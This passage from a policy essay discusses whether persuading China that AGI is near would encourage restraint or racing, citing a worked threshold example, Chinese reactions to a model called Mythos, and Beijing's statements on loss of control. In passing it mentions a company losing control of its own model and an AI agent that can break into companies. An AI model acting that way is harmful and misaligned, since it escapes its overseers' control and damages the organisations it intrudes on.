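If scepticism about AGI makes China unwilling to accept burdensome limits, Americans might try to change Chinese minds. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Smith (2026) wants China "properly scared" of AI. But Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told 80,000 Hours that dangerous outcomes would be very possible if Beijing came to believe in AGI late and felt far behind, and that a country pays more to catch up the later it starts. Qian writes that many people had welcomed Beijing's apparent lack of interest because it gave the United States time to extend its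 lead, or safety research time to catch up.

In the worked example, a higher p gives a government more reason to choose restraint only if it trusts the other side enough. If q is below the 40% threshold, convincing the government that AGI is near gives it more reason to race. An American who says that AGI will bring lasting dominance may lead China to place a higher value on the advantage it would give up. If that value rose from 4 to 12, racing would be the better choice for China even if the United States were certain to comply. An American who describes how a company lost control of its own model may instead raise China's estimate of the harm that restraint would avoid. One demonstration can raise both estimates, since an agent that can break into companies is frightening but also useful to an intelligence agency.

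The American precedent is discouraging but mixed. According to Transformer, belief in AGI led Biden officials to compete harder with China, but the administration also opened the Geneva talks on AI risk.

China's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 was similarly mixed. DeepSeek reportedly responded by seeking outside money. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of rapid progress, warned about loss of control and called on China and the United States to lead the world towards rules. MacCarthy and Schonander think the model's announcement restarted the push for official talks.

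Chinese institutions now describe the danger more openly. Thorbecke reports that an official safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. In November, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article on an intelligence explosion. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Chinese companies may believe in AGI without becoming more cautious. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to the hard safety problems.

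There is little direct evidence of what American attempts at persuasion achieve. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China in spring 2026 to make the case about the risk of losing control of AI. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. But people who agree to meet such visitors are likely to be receptive already, and their willingness to talk doesn't show that they changed their forecasts.

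American officials may have little say in whether Beijing comes to expect AGI, because Chinese leaders can see for themselves that the models are improving. But American officials can choose whether the two governments have working contacts by then. Despite his worry, Ball wants the two governments to start exchanging information about what their models can do and how they test them.
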